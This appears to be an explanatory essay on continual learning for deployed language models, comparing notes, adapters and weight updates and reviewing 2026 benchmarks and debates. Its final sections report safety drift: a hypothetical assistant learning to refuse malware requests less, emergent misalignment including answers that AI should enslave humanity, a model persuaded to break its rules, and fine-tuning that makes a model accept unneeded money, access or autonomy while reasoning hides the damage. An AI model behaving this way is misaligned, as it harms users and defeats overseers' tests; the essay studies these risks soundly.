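Test-time training normally starts each new text from the same weights, $W_0$. Behrouz and colleagues therefore classify it as a form of in-context learning, because what the model has learned disappears with the context. The fast weights could instead be kept between texts, and kmccleary3301's code has an option for this. But the outer loop would then have to prepare the model for a much longer series of updates than training usually includes. After fine-tuning, Hope still did well on BABILong at 10 million tokens, but that benchmark tests the model on one long document. The result doesn't show that the model would keep what it learned through months of unrelated conversations.

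The most direct attempt at lasting learning is a follow-up to Hope. Behrouz, Hashemi and colleagues (2026) argue in *Language Models Need Sleep* that Hope's updates only "postpone" forgetting, because they store new knowledge in the same limited capacity. Their model alternates between use and "sleep". During sleep, the program activates unused parameters in a slower part of the network and trains them to reproduce what the faster parts have learned. The model then practices on data it writes itself, using a refined version of SEAL's method.

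With this procedure, a model correctly answered 48.9% of questions about a passage it could no longer see, compared with 46.7% for SEAL in the same experiment. After training on 200 passages, it scored 46.2% and SEAL scored 43.2%. Without practice on self-written data, the scores fell to about 36%.

The researchers repeated the test with Manchu and Kalamang. With three rounds of consolidation, the model almost matched its single-language performance after learning both languages, while ordinary fine-tuning did worse than in-context learning on at least one of them. The paper reuses the names Hope-1 to Hope-3 from *Nested Learning*, but the numbers now refer to sleep stages instead of extra memory levels, which makes it hard to tell how much sleep adds to the earlier result.

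Knowledge that moves into the slower weights can outlast the context, unlike knowledge held in the fast weights of test-time training. But the 200 passages went into a single training run, and the language test had only two stages. A model in daily use would have to consolidate hundreds of times, and if each round activates new parameters, the model would have to keep growing or eventually overwrite something it had learned.

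## Should a deployed model store experience in weights or in notes?

For now, facts, records and personal preferences belong in notes, because models use them more reliably there and people can correct them. Changing the weights makes more sense for skills and habits that many tasks share, if the system gets trustworthy feedback on its work. But the evidence for weight updates is limited, since researchers have rarely compared them with a good set of notes on the same long task.

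### Five places to keep experience

The simplest way for an agent to keep its experience is to put everything it has done in a long prompt. With external memory, the notes stay outside the model and a search program adds the relevant ones to the prompt. A Cartridge is a trained replacement for a long prompt. It has the same format as the cache a server keeps for tokens it has already read, but it is much shorter. Training adjusts its numbers until the model answers roughly as it would with the full text. A per-user adapter is a small set of extra weights, such as a LoRA adapter, for one person or company. A developer can also keep updating the weights that all users share.

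| Place | What it stores | Cost of writing | Cost of reading | How it fails | How to undo it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long prompt | Full text of earlier work | Almost none | Grows with every task | Fills up; old text distracts the model | Delete the text |
| External memory | Selected notes and records | A little text generation | A search and a short addition to the prompt | Notes are wrong, outdated or not found | Edit or delete the note |
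| Cartridge | Compressed version of a text | A training run for each text | Small and constant | Loses details; goes out of date | Remove or retrain it |
| Per-user adapter | One user's facts and habits | Training for each user | Storage and loading for each user | New training overwrites old | Delete it or restore an older copy |
| Shared weights | Changed behavior for all users | Training, then new tests | None | Forgetting; bad feedback affects everyone | Restore older weights |

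Keeping past work in the prompt takes more compute as the history grows, because the model has to reread it for each new task. If each task leaves $L$ tokens of history and the model reads all of it once per task, it rereads $LN(N-1)/2$ tokens over $N$ tasks. With 2,000 tokens per task and 100 tasks, that is 9.9 million tokens, compared with 200,000 for a notes file kept at 2,000 tokens. Servers can reuse their cache for the unchanged start of a prompt, which reduces the compute needed for rereading but doesn't eliminate it.

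Giving each user an adapter mainly takes storage. For a model with 200 matrices of 4,096 by 4,096 weights, a LoRA adapter with $r=16$ would take about 52 megabytes in a 16-bit format, so a million users would need 52 terabytes. A large company could afford that, but an adapter or Cartridge works only with the model it was trained for. The company would have to retrain all of them for each new model, whereas a new model can read the old notes immediately.

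Notes are also much easier to correct than weights. A person can find a false statement in a file and delete it. Training spreads the effect of one conversation over many weights, so removing that effect usually means restoring an earlier copy of the model and repeating all the later training without that conversation.

### Measuring learning separately from ability

A strong model can do well on its tenth task without having learned anything from the first nine. To separate learning from ability, Asawa, Glaze and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Learning Bench*, ran each system through the same sequence of problems with and without its earlier experience. The gain on problem $t$ is

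$$g_t = r_t^{\text{with}} - r_t^{\text{without}}$$

where $r_t$ is the reward, or score, on that problem. For the run without experience, a reset wipes everything the system has stored before each problem. Both runs use the same system and the same problem, so the subtraction removes most of the effect of starting ability and difficulty.

To compare tasks with different scoring scales, the researchers divide the average gain by the room for improvement:

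$$\hat g = \frac{\bar r^{\text{with}}-\bar r^{\text{without}}}{r_{\max}-\bar r^{\text{without}}}$$

A system that averages 0.5 without experience and 0.6 with it, out of a maximum of 1, has a normalized gain of 20%. A weak system can have a large gain because it starts with mistakes that are easy to fix, so the benchmark also reports reward and cost.

Continual Learning Bench has six sequences of 12 to 120 problems each, covering software repair, radio signals, patient survival, database questions, poker and sales forecasts. Each sequence has a hidden structure that the system can discover. In the database task, for example, an agent answers 40 questions about an unfamiliar database, where prices are in cents for electronics and dollars for other products. It can make up to 15 exploratory queries per question, and its reward is the fraction of those queries it doesn't use. Halfway through,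 the database changes its table names and formats, so some of what the agent learned becomes false.

Shu, Jiménez Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026) present a benchmark with similar aims in *AGENTCL*. They argue that most earlier tests measured how well agents find and use information in long conversations or documents. Their benchmark uses controlled sequences of coding, research and language-reasoning tasks. According to *From AutoResearch to Continual AutoResearch* (2026), these test an agent's memory and its ability to combine lessons from different tasks.

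*AhaBench* (2026) varies the experience a model gets before a fixed test. Experience helped some models, but every model lost much of its gain when the hints were withdrawn. In *EmbodiedCLBench* (2026), agents in a simulated physical world did better on new, advanced tasks after practicing basic ones, but more practice did not consistently help more. *ContinualSkillBench* found that working through related tasks in order usually helped, though the benefit varied widely between models and subjects.

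In the *Continual Learning Exam* (2026), the best of 17 systems completed 47.67% of the levels in 120 five-level sequences based on professional work. Final scores like this are limited evidence of learning because they also reflect what the system could already do.

### Is a full history better than notes?

Asawa and colleagues conclude that keeping the full history in the prompt works better than dedicated memory systems. The table shows normalized gains in percent, with 95% confidence intervals. The notepad is a set of notes that the model updates itself. Mem0 automatically extracts memories and retrieves the ten most relevant. ACE edits a playbook of lessons after each problem.

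| Model | Full history | Notepad | Mem0 | ACE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 25.4 ± 3.6 | 18.2 ± 3.4 | – | – |
| GPT-5.4 | 20.1 ± 9.1 | 7.8 ± 3.0 | 20.2 ± 5.9 | 8.6 ± 2.5 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 6.2 ± 3.8 | 9.4 ± 3.0 | – | – |

With GPT-5.4, Mem0 did as well as the full history, and both cost about $18 per run. With Gemini, the notepad was slightly ahead, but within the margin of error. ACE did badly for its price of $63. The sequences are short, which favors keeping the full history. An agent that worked for a year would have to discard or summarize most of its history.

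Notes and full histories also seem to help in different ways. The researchers measured the gain on the first problem after each change in the environment, when the system has only old experience to draw on, and the gain on later problems. The notepad with Sonnet 4.6 was best at carrying old lessons across a change. The full history and Claude Code, a coding agent that summarizes its conversation as the conversation gets longer, were better at adapting afterward.

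In a talk transcribed in Snorkel AI's *Continual Learning Bench* (2026), Asawa suggested that notes can hurt because a model may be too confident in a conclusion it has written down to revise it when new information arrives. But better storage would not fix every failure, because some came from poor reasoning about feedback. In the sales task, one agent learned that its forecast was too high and lowered it, then learned that the new one was too low and went back to the original number.

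In late November 2026, the public leaderboard for Snorkel AI's *Continual Learning Bench* still listed 12 systems, none with a model newer than Claude Opus 4.7 or GPT-5.4. Newer models may make better use of notes. Anthropic reported in June 2026 that giving Claude Fable 5 a persistent set of files improved its play in the card game Slay the Spire three times as much as it did for Opus 4.8. This is only one game, and Anthropic's announcement did not give the underlying scores. But if the pattern is general, notes will become more useful as models improve, without any new method of continual learning.

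### Training prompts and training weights

The broadest comparison of prompt and weight updates is *When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* (2026), which tested eight methods on the 8-billion-parameter model Qwen3-8B. ACE and GEPA changed only the prompt. GEPA repeatedly rewrites the model's instructions and keeps the versions that score best. Four methods trained the weights: supervised fine-tuning, SDFT, GRPO and SDPO. The researchers also tested Cartridges and a form of test-time training that discards its weight changes after each input.

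In one experiment, a model learned tool use, then finance questions, then biology, with 500 training examples for each. GEPA raised finance accuracy by almost 40%, but lost nearly all of that during the biology stage. SDFT was the only method that finished at or above its starting level on all three tasks. Cartridges and test-time training showed no steady improvement.

GEPA's forgetting happened because new instructions replaced the old ones. A developer could easily avoid this by saving the finance instructions and loading them for finance questions, but the system would then have to recognize which instructions each question needs, as it would with separate adapters.

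The second experiment used facts that changed on Wikipedia between November 2025 and February 2026. The researchers gave the model three updates of 500 facts each and tested it on both changed and unchanged facts. They scored answers by F1, which measures how closely an answer matches the correct one on a scale from 0 to 1. GEPA scored highest on changed facts, with 0.18 after the first update and 0.24 after the third, but its score on unchanged facts fell from 0.32 to 0.26. SDFT's fell from about 0.30 to 0.15. GRPO was the only weight-training method whose scores on changed and unchanged facts did not move in opposite directions, and it averaged 1.6 points above the original model.

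The paper concludes from this that online reinforcement learning adapts best to new facts. O'Neill found that GRPO could not teach a model invented facts, because the model never guessed them. The two findings can both hold because real updates are easier to guess. If a company has a new chief executive, the model may already name that person occasionally, which gives GRPO a correct answer to reward.

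But even the best scores in the Wikipedia experiment were low, and none of the eight methods looked up the current facts. The experiment compared ways of training prompts and weights, so it provides little evidence against notes. With lookup, an update only requires replacing a record. In the experiments by Ren and colleagues, a simple lookup system answered about twice as many direct questions about new facts as the best edited model.

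The third experiment tested learning from weak signals. The model read companies' annual reports from 2015 to 2020, one year at a time, and predicted whether each stock would rise or fall over the next 30 days. GRPO got worse on both past and future years, probably because chance often decided which predictions earned a reward. GEPA and ACE also got worse on future years. SDFT's accuracy on future years rose to about 62%, while Cartridges stayed between 55% and 58% on both past and future years. But the last figures for future years cover only one or two years, so a lucky tendency to predict "up" or "down" could explain part of SDFT's result.

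These experiments are limited as tests of particular methods. They used the model from the previous stage as SDFT's teacher, which differs from the original design. The paper also describes SDPO as training on pairs of preferred and rejected answers, but the method of that name in Wang and colleagues' experiments works differently.

In a final experiment, agents carried out chains of actions in an email program, such as creating a label, renaming it and applying it to a message. Giving a 32-billion-parameter model a playbook of lessons from earlier attempts raised its success rate on three-step chains from 32.4% to 46.5%. Fine-tuning raised an 8-billion-parameter model's success rate on three-step chains from zero to 40.0%, but the model reached only 6.7% on ten-step chains. This smaller model was trained on a stronger agent's successful attempts, so it was not learning from its own experience.

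### Systems that learn from use

Memory features in chat assistants such as ChatGPT work like notes. The assistant saves information about the user as text and adds it to later prompts, without changing the model's weights. The user can delete saved memories.

Cursor updates shared weights several times a day. The company reported in September 2025 that its Tab model, which suggests code edits as programmers type, handled more than 400 million requests a day. Cursor released a version, recorded which suggestions users accepted, and trained the next version on those responses. Each cycle took one and a half to two hours. In the company's simplified example, an accepted suggestion earns a reward of 0.75, a rejected one −0.25, and no suggestion zero. If $p$ is the probability that the user accepts, the expected reward for making a suggestion is

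$$0.75\,p-0.25\,(1-p)=p-0.25$$

so the model learns to stay silent when $p$ is below 25%. The new model made 21% fewer suggestions than its predecessor, and users accepted them at a 28% higher rate.

This task suits weight updates unusually well. Feedback arrives within seconds and in huge quantities, and a model that learns when to interrupt a programmer is more useful to every user. Most assistants get much less feedback, and it is harder to interpret. Developers may also be unable to use it. Anthropic, for example, keeps business customers' data from Fable 5 for 30 days for safety purposes but says it will not train new Claude models on it.

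*CLaaS* (Fallah, Naihin and colleagues, 2026) describes a research system that learns from far fewer interactions. An agent uses it through an ordinary chat interface. A checking program scores each finished conversation, and the system stores it in a replay buffer. Once the buffer has enough examples, a training program draws a random batch, updates a LoRA adapter and loads it into the running server, so the weights can change while the agent is working. GRPO would not work here because it needs several attempts at the same prompt, and a real conversation happens only once.

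The CLaaS test used Qwen3-8B, which had to obey several rules in its instructions while another model tried to persuade it to break them. The attacking model adapted as Qwen3-8B improved. The test had 100 scenarios in five groups of 20. The table shows results in percent, with forgetting averaged over the earlier groups.

| Method | Final success rate | Forgetting |
|---|---|---|
| No learning | 27.2 | – |
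| Earlier examples in the prompt | 24.1 | 8.9 |
| CLaaS with PPO | 49.0 | 5.4 |
| CLaaS with SDPO | 75.2 | 4.2 |

Reusing old conversations was important. With another reinforcement learning method, results improved as the system kept each conversation longer, up to 25 updates. Beyond that, training became unstable because the conversations came from a model too different from the current one. With SDPO, training stayed stable when conversations were kept for 50 updates.

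This is the best evidence here that a model can learn a habit in its weights from its own limited experience. But the prompt-based method was a weak baseline, since it did worse than no learning, and the researchers did not try a playbook that described the attacker's tricks. They also measured forgetting only on earlier scenarios of the same task. SDPO damaged other skills in Wang and colleagues' experiments, so CLaaS needs to be tested on other skills too. A more realistic trial might resemble the benchmark in *MetaClaw* (2026), which covers 44 simulated workdays under rules that change with the user's feedback.

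### Which experience belongs where?

Notes are the clear choice for facts that change, such as a customer's latest decision, and for exact details, such as an account number. They also suit most personal preferences, which take only a few sentences to record. An adapter might work better for preferences that are hard to put into words, such as a writer's style, but none of these studies tested that.

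A Cartridge could suit a long text that rarely changes and that a model reads thousands of times, such as a company's technical manual, because the compute used to train the Cartridge would be spread over many uses. The July comparison tested Cartridges mainly on learning new tasks, so it is not a good test of this use.

Lessons about a particular workplace should start as notes, because an agent can use a new note on its next task and a wrong one is easy to remove. If the same lesson proves useful across many tasks, and a program or a user's response can reliably check the results, the developer can train it into the weights. Keeping the original records makes this safer, because the developer can retrain from them if the update goes wrong or a new base model arrives. Where success depends heavily on luck, as with stock prices, an agent can learn the wrong lesson from frequent updates to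 either its prompts or its weights.

Nobody has yet tested this division of labor over hundreds of tasks with a leading model. Continual Learning Bench left out weight updates, and the July comparison used a small model and left out lookup. Asawa expects notes and other methods that don't change the weights to keep improving for another year or two, but thinks weight updates will work better in the long run. He would train models from scratch, teaching them to learn before giving them extensive knowledge, so today's difficulties with updating finished models may be weak evidence about that approach.

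## Would learning after deployment add abilities that scaling does not?

Learning after deployment would probably help most in long jobs inside one organization, where much of what a worker needs to know is private, unwritten or recent. On most other tasks, frozen weights do not seem to have been the main limit so far. In 2026, models that could not update their weights finished software tasks that take a skilled person a day or more, and proved famous open conjectures. Nobody has yet published a comparison long enough to show whether such models could also handle months of work in one organization by relying on notes.

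The best-known case for continual learning comes from Dwarkesh Patel, who interviews AI researchers. In an essay for the Dwarkesh Podcast (2025), he described spending more than a hundred hours building language-model tools for jobs such as cleaning up transcripts and choosing clips. He rated the models five out of ten, and he could not help them improve the way his human editors had. In his view, people are useful mainly because they build up context, examine their own failures and get a little better with practice. As a list of premises, the argument runs as follows:

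1. Much of the skill that makes a worker useful is local to one workplace, hard to put into words, or new.
2. A developer cannot put all of it in the training data before release.
3. Prompts and notes cannot make up for what the training left out.
4. A model with frozen weights therefore has a ceiling that more compute will not raise.

### Is the world too large to learn in advance?

Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, and his former student Khurram Javed give the most general reason why training data cannot be enough. Their big world hypothesis, as quoted in *On Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (2025), is that in many decision problems "the agent is orders of magnitude smaller than the environment". The agent's model of the world can therefore only be an approximation, and Sutton and Javed told Sequoia Capital that the agent has to keep updating it. They founded a company,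 Oak Lab, on this idea in 2026.

They argue that a larger model would not solve the problem, because the computing power that makes larger models possible also makes the world more complex. For example, a trading firm's model has to predict a market in which rival firms use models of the same size. *The World Is Bigger! A Computationally-Embedded Perspective on the Big World Hypothesis* (2025) formalizes this argument by treating the agent as a program that runs inside the same computer as its world. It proves that such an agent, whatever its capacity, is equivalent to one that observes only part of an environment with infinitely many states.

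Continual learning could let a model use its limited capacity for the skills a particular workplace needs. Suppose the world contains 1,000 equally useful skills, a model has room for 100, and one workplace needs 50. A model trained without knowing the workplace would have about five of those 50, while one that could swap skills after deployment could learn them all. A model that can't learn after deployment would have about 25 if it had five times the capacity, but only about five if the number of skills in the world also grew fivefold.

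Silver and Sutton (2025), in *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, predict that agents will become superhuman by learning mostly from experience instead of human data. Sutton doesn't think simulations can replace that experience, and has called any simulation of the world "microscopic" (quoted in The Next Web, 2026). Patel, summarizing Sutton's view for the Dwarkesh Podcast, adds that most of a language model's compute goes into running it after release, when it learns nothing.

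But an agent can also get experience before release, for example through reinforcement learning on coding problems, and the skills it learns this way stay in the weights. Patel answers that people build the environments for this training, so the model learns only the skills that someone thought to include.

The opposing view is the Platonic representation hypothesis, which Huh and colleagues proposed in 2024. The more tasks a model has to solve, the fewer functions can solve them all, so large models should converge on the same description of reality. If that is right, an agent with broad enough training could handle the real world without further changes to its weights.

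Even such an agent could not know what a company decided yesterday without reading about it. The big world hypothesis implies that an agent must take in new information after release, but this is a weak argument for weight updates because the agent could use notes or a search instead. *Position* (2026) argues that many deployed agents should never stop learning, but accepts that some systems don't need to keep learning. Its argument is about agents that still receive a reward signal after release and meet situations their training did not include.

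### Can notes replace practice?

In Dwarkesh Podcast's *8 Predictions for the Era of Continual Learning*, from August 2026, Patel argues by analogy that written instructions can't replace practice. A student who has never played the saxophone tries it once and makes a mistake. The teacher sends her away and writes instructions for the next student, who has never played either. Patel concludes that even if this were repeated with endless students, no written instructions would let a newcomer play well on the first try.

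This is convincing for a skill that the reader lacks entirely. But a pretrained model is more like a professional musician joining a new band, who might need only a few pages on the band's arrangements to perform that evening. Workplace learning includes both kinds, learning the instrument and learning the arrangements. Better pretraining gives the model more general skill to start with, so more of what it has to learn at work is like learning the arrangements.

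Patel's own experience with the models is better evidence. When he wrote an essay with one, its suggestions were bad for several paragraphs and improved once it had seen his rewrites, but the improvement was lost when the session ended. He also found that the coding agent Claude Code often undid an optimization they had worked out together, because its summary of the conversation left out the reason for it. Updating the weights might not have prevented that, since fast weights also lose details, as the tests with hidden numbers showed.

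Nathan Lambert, a language-model researcher, replied in his newsletter, Interconnects, that Patel was describing "a systems problem rather than a learning problem". Lambert knew of nobody who had put all the relevant context of their job into a form a model could read. He had never tried it with his own newsletter writing, though all of it came to about 500,000 tokens by a model's estimate and would have fit in an existing context window. He expected longer contexts, better retrieval and more compute to produce systems that look the same as continual learning from the outside.

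Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, takes a similar position. In a February 2026 interview with Patel, he said that pretraining, reinforcement learning and in-context learning "may just be enough" to reach what he calls a country of geniuses in a data center. He described in-context learning as somewhat weaker and shorter-lived than human learning on the job. His main example was programming, where a model can read a whole codebase into its context instead of spending six months learning it. Patel objected that few other jobs have a written record as complete as a codebase. The objection seems right, though a company that wanted to use such agents could start keeping better records.

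The number of tokens needed to record six months of work depends on what the record includes. At 30,000 tokens per working day, a million-token window holds about 33 working days, and six months (roughly 125 working days) would need 3.75 million tokens. Patel suggested 10 to 100 million, or 80,000 to 800,000 a day, which may be more realistic if the record includes meetings, video or an agent's own reasoning. He also said that users report worse results in very long contexts. Amodei considers this an engineering problem, because developers can train on longer contexts and find ways to store the larger cache these require.

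Amodei told Patel that Anthropic was working on continual learning and had a good chance of solving it within a year or two. Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* reports that he had said in August 2025 that it was probably "not as difficult as it seems", and that his colleague Sholto Douglas predicted a satisfying solution in 2026. It also reports that Ilya Sutskever, a cofounder of OpenAI who now runs Safe Superintelligence, agrees with Patel that the problem is a serious bottleneck. EconoTimes' *DeepSeek Transcript Puts Continual Learning at Center of AI Research* (2026) describes a transcript attributed to Liang Wenfeng, founder of the Chinese company DeepSeek, that puts continual learning at the center of the company's research. DeepSeek had not confirmed the transcript when the article appeared. This interest suggests that laboratories expect continual learning to be valuable, but a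 large cost saving would justify the research even if notes could do the same job.

### What could copies of a model learn together?

Patel's most ambitious claim is that a model whose copies learn every job at once could quickly become superintelligent, even without better algorithms. A person who learns something has to teach colleagues one by one, but copies of a model could combine what each of them learns. If an accountant encounters a certain billing error once in 1,000 working days, or about once in four years, 10,000 copies of a model doing the same work would encounter it ten times a day between them.

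It is less clear how the copies would combine their knowledge. One possibility is to merge their weights, as the K2 Team did with five experts, but merging thousands of copies that change every day would be much harder. Patel concedes that pooling knowledge may be more difficult than updating one user's weights.

A simpler approach is to pool the records. The developer collects useful sessions and trains one shared model on them, as Cursor does for its code suggestions. In a reply to Patel, a coauthor of *AI 2027*, a scenario of rapid AI progress, described a similar path, with fine-tuning weekly and later daily on a growing share of real work. If a developer releases a new model every four months, the average wait between a lesson and the next release is two months. With weekly updates, the wait is three or four days, which for most purposes would be hard to tell apart from continuous learning.

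Pooling also fits poorly with the claim that useful skill is local. One company's unwritten rules are of little use to another, and they may be confidential. A lesson that would help thousands of companies is much easier to include in the next model's ordinary training data. Pooled learning would therefore add the most when a lesson is widely useful but no developer would have thought to train for it, as with the rare billing error.

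Laboratories now pay for practice environments that teach models to use web browsers or build spreadsheets. Patel (2025), in *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, sees a contradiction in this, because he thinks the training would be pointless if models could soon learn these skills on the job. But teaching a skill once and copying it to every user can be cheaper than having each copy of the model learn it, so the spending is weak evidence of how close continual learning is.

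### What does the record of 2026 change?

The proofs weaken the claim that training data limits what a model can do, because they show that a frozen model can produce new results. A proof of an open conjecture cannot be in the data, so the model has to construct it from skills and knowledge it already has. Mathematics is a favorable case, though, because a model can practice on problems with checkable answers before release and can also check its work on the new problem.

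Frozen models can also adapt to unfamiliar surroundings, at least for a while. ARC-AGI-3 is a benchmark of interactive environments where an agent must discover the rules and the goal without instructions. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with the standard test software and 99.9% with software that preserved the model's reasoning between requests. The weights were the same in both cases, so most of the shortfall with the standard software came from discarding that reasoning. Lambert had described this kind of failure, although exploring a small game takes much less time than learning a job.

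Progress on software tasks is a third reason to doubt that the lack of on-the-job learning was the main bottleneck. In a 2025 reply to Patel, AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt wrote that models could not match what a person does in three hours of independent software work. He attributed this to confusion and poor performance as agents, and thought the lack of on-the-job learning was the limit for only some tasks, perhaps including Patel's. Models have since progressed to tasks of a day or more without updating their weights, which supports his explanation. As these other weaknesses diminish, though, a lack of local experience may account for a larger share of the remaining failures.

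None of this is much evidence about months of work inside one organization. A conjecture is stated precisely and has a public literature, and others can check a proposed proof. In an office job, the goals shift, feedback may be late or indirect, and the reasons for the company's practices may not be written down. The premises that much useful skill is local and that training before release cannot include it therefore still stand. The open question is whether a very capable model can learn enough of this skill from records and conversations.

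Patel's team provides a small example of what an agent can do with notes. An advertisement in Patel (2026), *AI researchers debate how close we are to recursive self-improvement*, describes an agent, Grok Bot, that reads transcripts of rough cuts, suggests edits using a file of his preferences and sends him candidate clips. These are close to the tasks that frustrated him in 2025. An advertisement is poor evidence of quality. Patel also still employs editors, so the agent has taken over only part of the job.

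### Would existing models improve quickly?

If continual learning requires a new method, existing models might improve suddenly once someone finds it. This possibility is called a continual learning overhang. The models already have broad knowledge, and their users generate enormous numbers of work sessions, so the models would have plenty to learn from as soon as the method worked. In June 2025 Patel expected "a huge discontinuity" in the models' value.

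Greenblatt's reply includes a calculation that makes the largest version of this claim hard to believe. He puts the computation a human brain does in a lifetime at about $3\times10^{23}$ operations and expects training runs of about $10^{27}$ soon. The ratio is

$$\frac{10^{27}}{3\times10^{23}}\approx 3{,}300$$

A method that learned as much from each experience as a person does, with as little computation, could therefore fit 3,300 lifetimes of learning into one training run. Greenblatt concludes that such a method would produce vastly superhuman systems almost at once. He thinks early methods will probably either learn less from each example or need much more computation per example, which would slow progress.

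A lack of reliable feedback could also slow progress. Greenblatt says models are worse than people at judging their own work in a way that stays reliable when they train on those judgments. Millions of recorded sessions are of limited use if nobody can tell which went well. Bing Liu, who wrote a textbook on continual learning, told Transformer that a system with human-level learning would also have to collect its own training data and work out what problem it was trying to solve.

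Serving personal weights can also be expensive. Patel estimates that a sparse model such as DeepSeek-V3 uses its hardware efficiently only when it generates more than 2,400 sequences at a time. A large company could produce that much traffic for its own version of the model, but one person's version running alone might need over 100 times as much compute per answer. Small adapters would avoid most of this extra compute if they could hold enough of what the model learned.

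An overhang also requires a method that works on existing models. In the Dwarkesh Podcast episode *Richard Sutton*, Patel understands Sutton to mean that continual learning will need a new architecture, no matter how much language models are scaled up. If so, continual learning would not directly improve today's models, and developers would have to train new ones from scratch. Self-distillation fits an overhang better because it updates ordinary models, but so far researchers have shown it working only on short sequences of skills.

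Patel moved toward a gradual view. In a December 2025 piece for the Dwarkesh Podcast, he compared continual learning with in-context learning, which GPT-3 demonstrated in 2020 and which developers are still improving. He expected an early version within a year and human-level learning after another five to ten years, and he did not expect the first laboratory that made it work to gain a runaway lead. By August 2026 he gave more weight to a feedback loop in which the best model attracts more demanding work, learns from it and pulls further ahead. These views are compatible if the first version is weak and the lead grows slowly.

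A moderate overhang therefore seems more likely than a sudden jump. Tasks with plentiful, reliable feedback could improve within weeks of a working method, as Cursor's code suggestions do now, while jobs with rare or ambiguous feedback would take much longer. Scaling could also help indirectly, by producing frozen models that speed up the search for a method. The *AI 2027* coauthor expects automated AI researchers to do this, so he gives even odds of flexible online learning by the end of 2028, compared with Patel's 2032.

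### What measurement would separate the two views?

The most direct test would put two systems built on the same model to work in the same organizations for at least six months. One would update its weights from experience. The other would keep them frozen and use the best available notes, search and long context. Both would need the same feedback and the same total budget, including the compute for training, reading and serving. After $t$ months, evaluators would give both systems new tasks from the same workplace and record the difference in their scores:

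$$D_t = r_t^{\text{weights}} - r_t^{\text{notes}}$$

If Patel is right, $D_t$ should grow over the months, because the frozen system stops improving while the other keeps improving. If Lambert and Amodei are right, it should stay small. Repeating the test with a more capable model would show whether scaling closes any gap.

Evaluators should also measure how much more compute the frozen system needs to match the one that keeps learning. If it needs three times as much after one month and still three times as much after six, learning in the weights saves compute but adds no new ability. If the multiple rises every month, or no amount of compute closes the gap, that would be evidence of a limit on what the frozen system can do.

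A further step would test the saxophone argument. After six months, the model that learned in its weights would write the best handbook it could, and the frozen model would read it and could ask questions. If the frozen model caught up, text could hold the knowledge, and the original notes had left it out. If it stayed behind, part of the skill might be impossible to write down. The handbook might also be incomplete, since O'Neill found that models could not reliably list the facts they had learned. Human experts could check for this by adding whatever they noticed was missing.

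## How can a model that keeps changing be tested?

A developer can test each new version of a changing model, release it only if it passes, and return to an earlier version if problems appear later. This is manageable when all users share one model that changes every few weeks. Nobody has shown that it would work for thousands of personal copies that learn every day. Small updates can also change a model's behavior on unrelated subjects, which the developer may not think to test.

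In *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026), the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative explains that safety testers assume people will use the same model they tested. If the weights are frozen, a test report stays valid until the next release, but if they change with use, the report no longer describes the current model.

The essay gives the example of a coding assistant that passes its tests for refusing to write malware and then learns from its users. Most people who argue with a refusal are legitimate security professionals or annoyed programmers. If training rewards the assistant for satisfying them, it may gradually refuse less, even if no one attacks it. It may also learn hacking techniques from security researchers, so the earlier report would understate what it can do. These scenarios are hypothetical, and according to the essay, continual learning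 at scale had not yet reached frontier models.

### Slow drift, sudden change and diverging copies

Pacchiardi, Paskov and colleagues, in *Continual Learning Requires Evaluating Trajectories*, treat the answer $y$ to a prompt $x$ as a random draw that also depends on the system's internal state $z_t$:

$$y\sim p(y\mid z_t,x)$$

A model's state includes its weights and any stored notes, so a model with frozen weights still changes with use if it keeps a notes file. A test at release measures the model's behavior only in its state at that time, $z_0$.

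Slow drift is hard to detect because each step is small. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (Kaplan, 2026) found that a behavioral test with 30 questions, each in six wordings, could reliably detect a change of about 3 percentage points in a model that reasons before it answers. If each daily update made bad answers 0.1 points more common, almost every new version would pass a comparison with the previous day's version, but after a year bad answers would be 36 points more common. Comparing each version with the one originally approved would reveal the drift after about a month. Detecting a single day's change of 0.1 points would take about 900 times as many questions, because the error shrinks only with the square root of their number.

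A sudden change is easier to detect than a gradual one, but it can do harm before the next test. In Wang and colleagues' experiments, for example, the self-distilled model collapsed within one training stage of at most 50 steps. Testing before release would catch such a failure, but a weekly check on a live model could miss it for days.

Each personal copy learns from a different user, so each needs its own tests. Kaplan's test collects two answers to each of 180 prompts, so testing 10,000 copies every day would take 3.6 million answers for one trait. That is about seven times as many answers as the users would request if each sent 50 messages a day. With the usual 5% significance threshold, about 500 copies a day would appear to have changed by chance. Pacchiardi and colleagues conclude that testing after every update is infeasible for systems like this.

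### Can a small update change unrelated behavior?

In 2023, Qi and colleagues found that fine-tuning can weaken a model's safety training even when the new data is harmless. In 2025, Betley and colleagues reported that a model fine-tuned to write insecure code began giving harmful answers to unrelated questions, including that AI should enslave humanity, an effect called emergent misalignment. According to Kaplan's summary, the same code had little effect when the training data presented it as serving an educational purpose.

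Later work reproduced the effect with other data, though its size varies widely. In a study of nine open models, training on insecure code raised the rate of misaligned answers from 0.07% to only 0.68%. In *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026), fine-tuning Llama-3.3-70B on risky financial data raised the rate from 0 to 40.7%. Pushing the model's internal activations toward honesty lowered it only to 20–25%.

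Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) found in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* that the damage also differs between test questions, and that a model's activations before fine-tuning help predict which answers will be worst afterward. Developers might be able to use these predictions to choose test questions.

Kaplan's experiments show how easily a test can miss the damage. He fine-tuned Qwen3.5-9B on 6,000 medical questions and varied the share of answers that were subtly harmful. He then tested whether the model would turn down money, access or autonomy that its task did not require. The table shows how many percentage points the rate of good answers changed relative to a model trained only on correct medical advice.

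| Harmful share of training answers | Reasoning on | Reasoning off |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 0.0 | −4.7 |
| 50% | −0.9 | −15.0 |
| 75% | −1.2 | −30.4 |
| 90% | −8.7 | −36.1 |
| 100% | −12.1 | −42.9 |

The model trained on 75% harmful answers looked normal with reasoning on, but the same weights gave far worse answers with reasoning off. Readings of the model's internal activations also moved steadily as the harmful share grew. A gradual change in the weights can therefore look like a sudden change in behavior, here between 75% and 90% harmful answers. A few hundred tokens of reasoning hid most of the damage, so an operator who turns reasoning off to save money may be using a model that nobody has properly tested.

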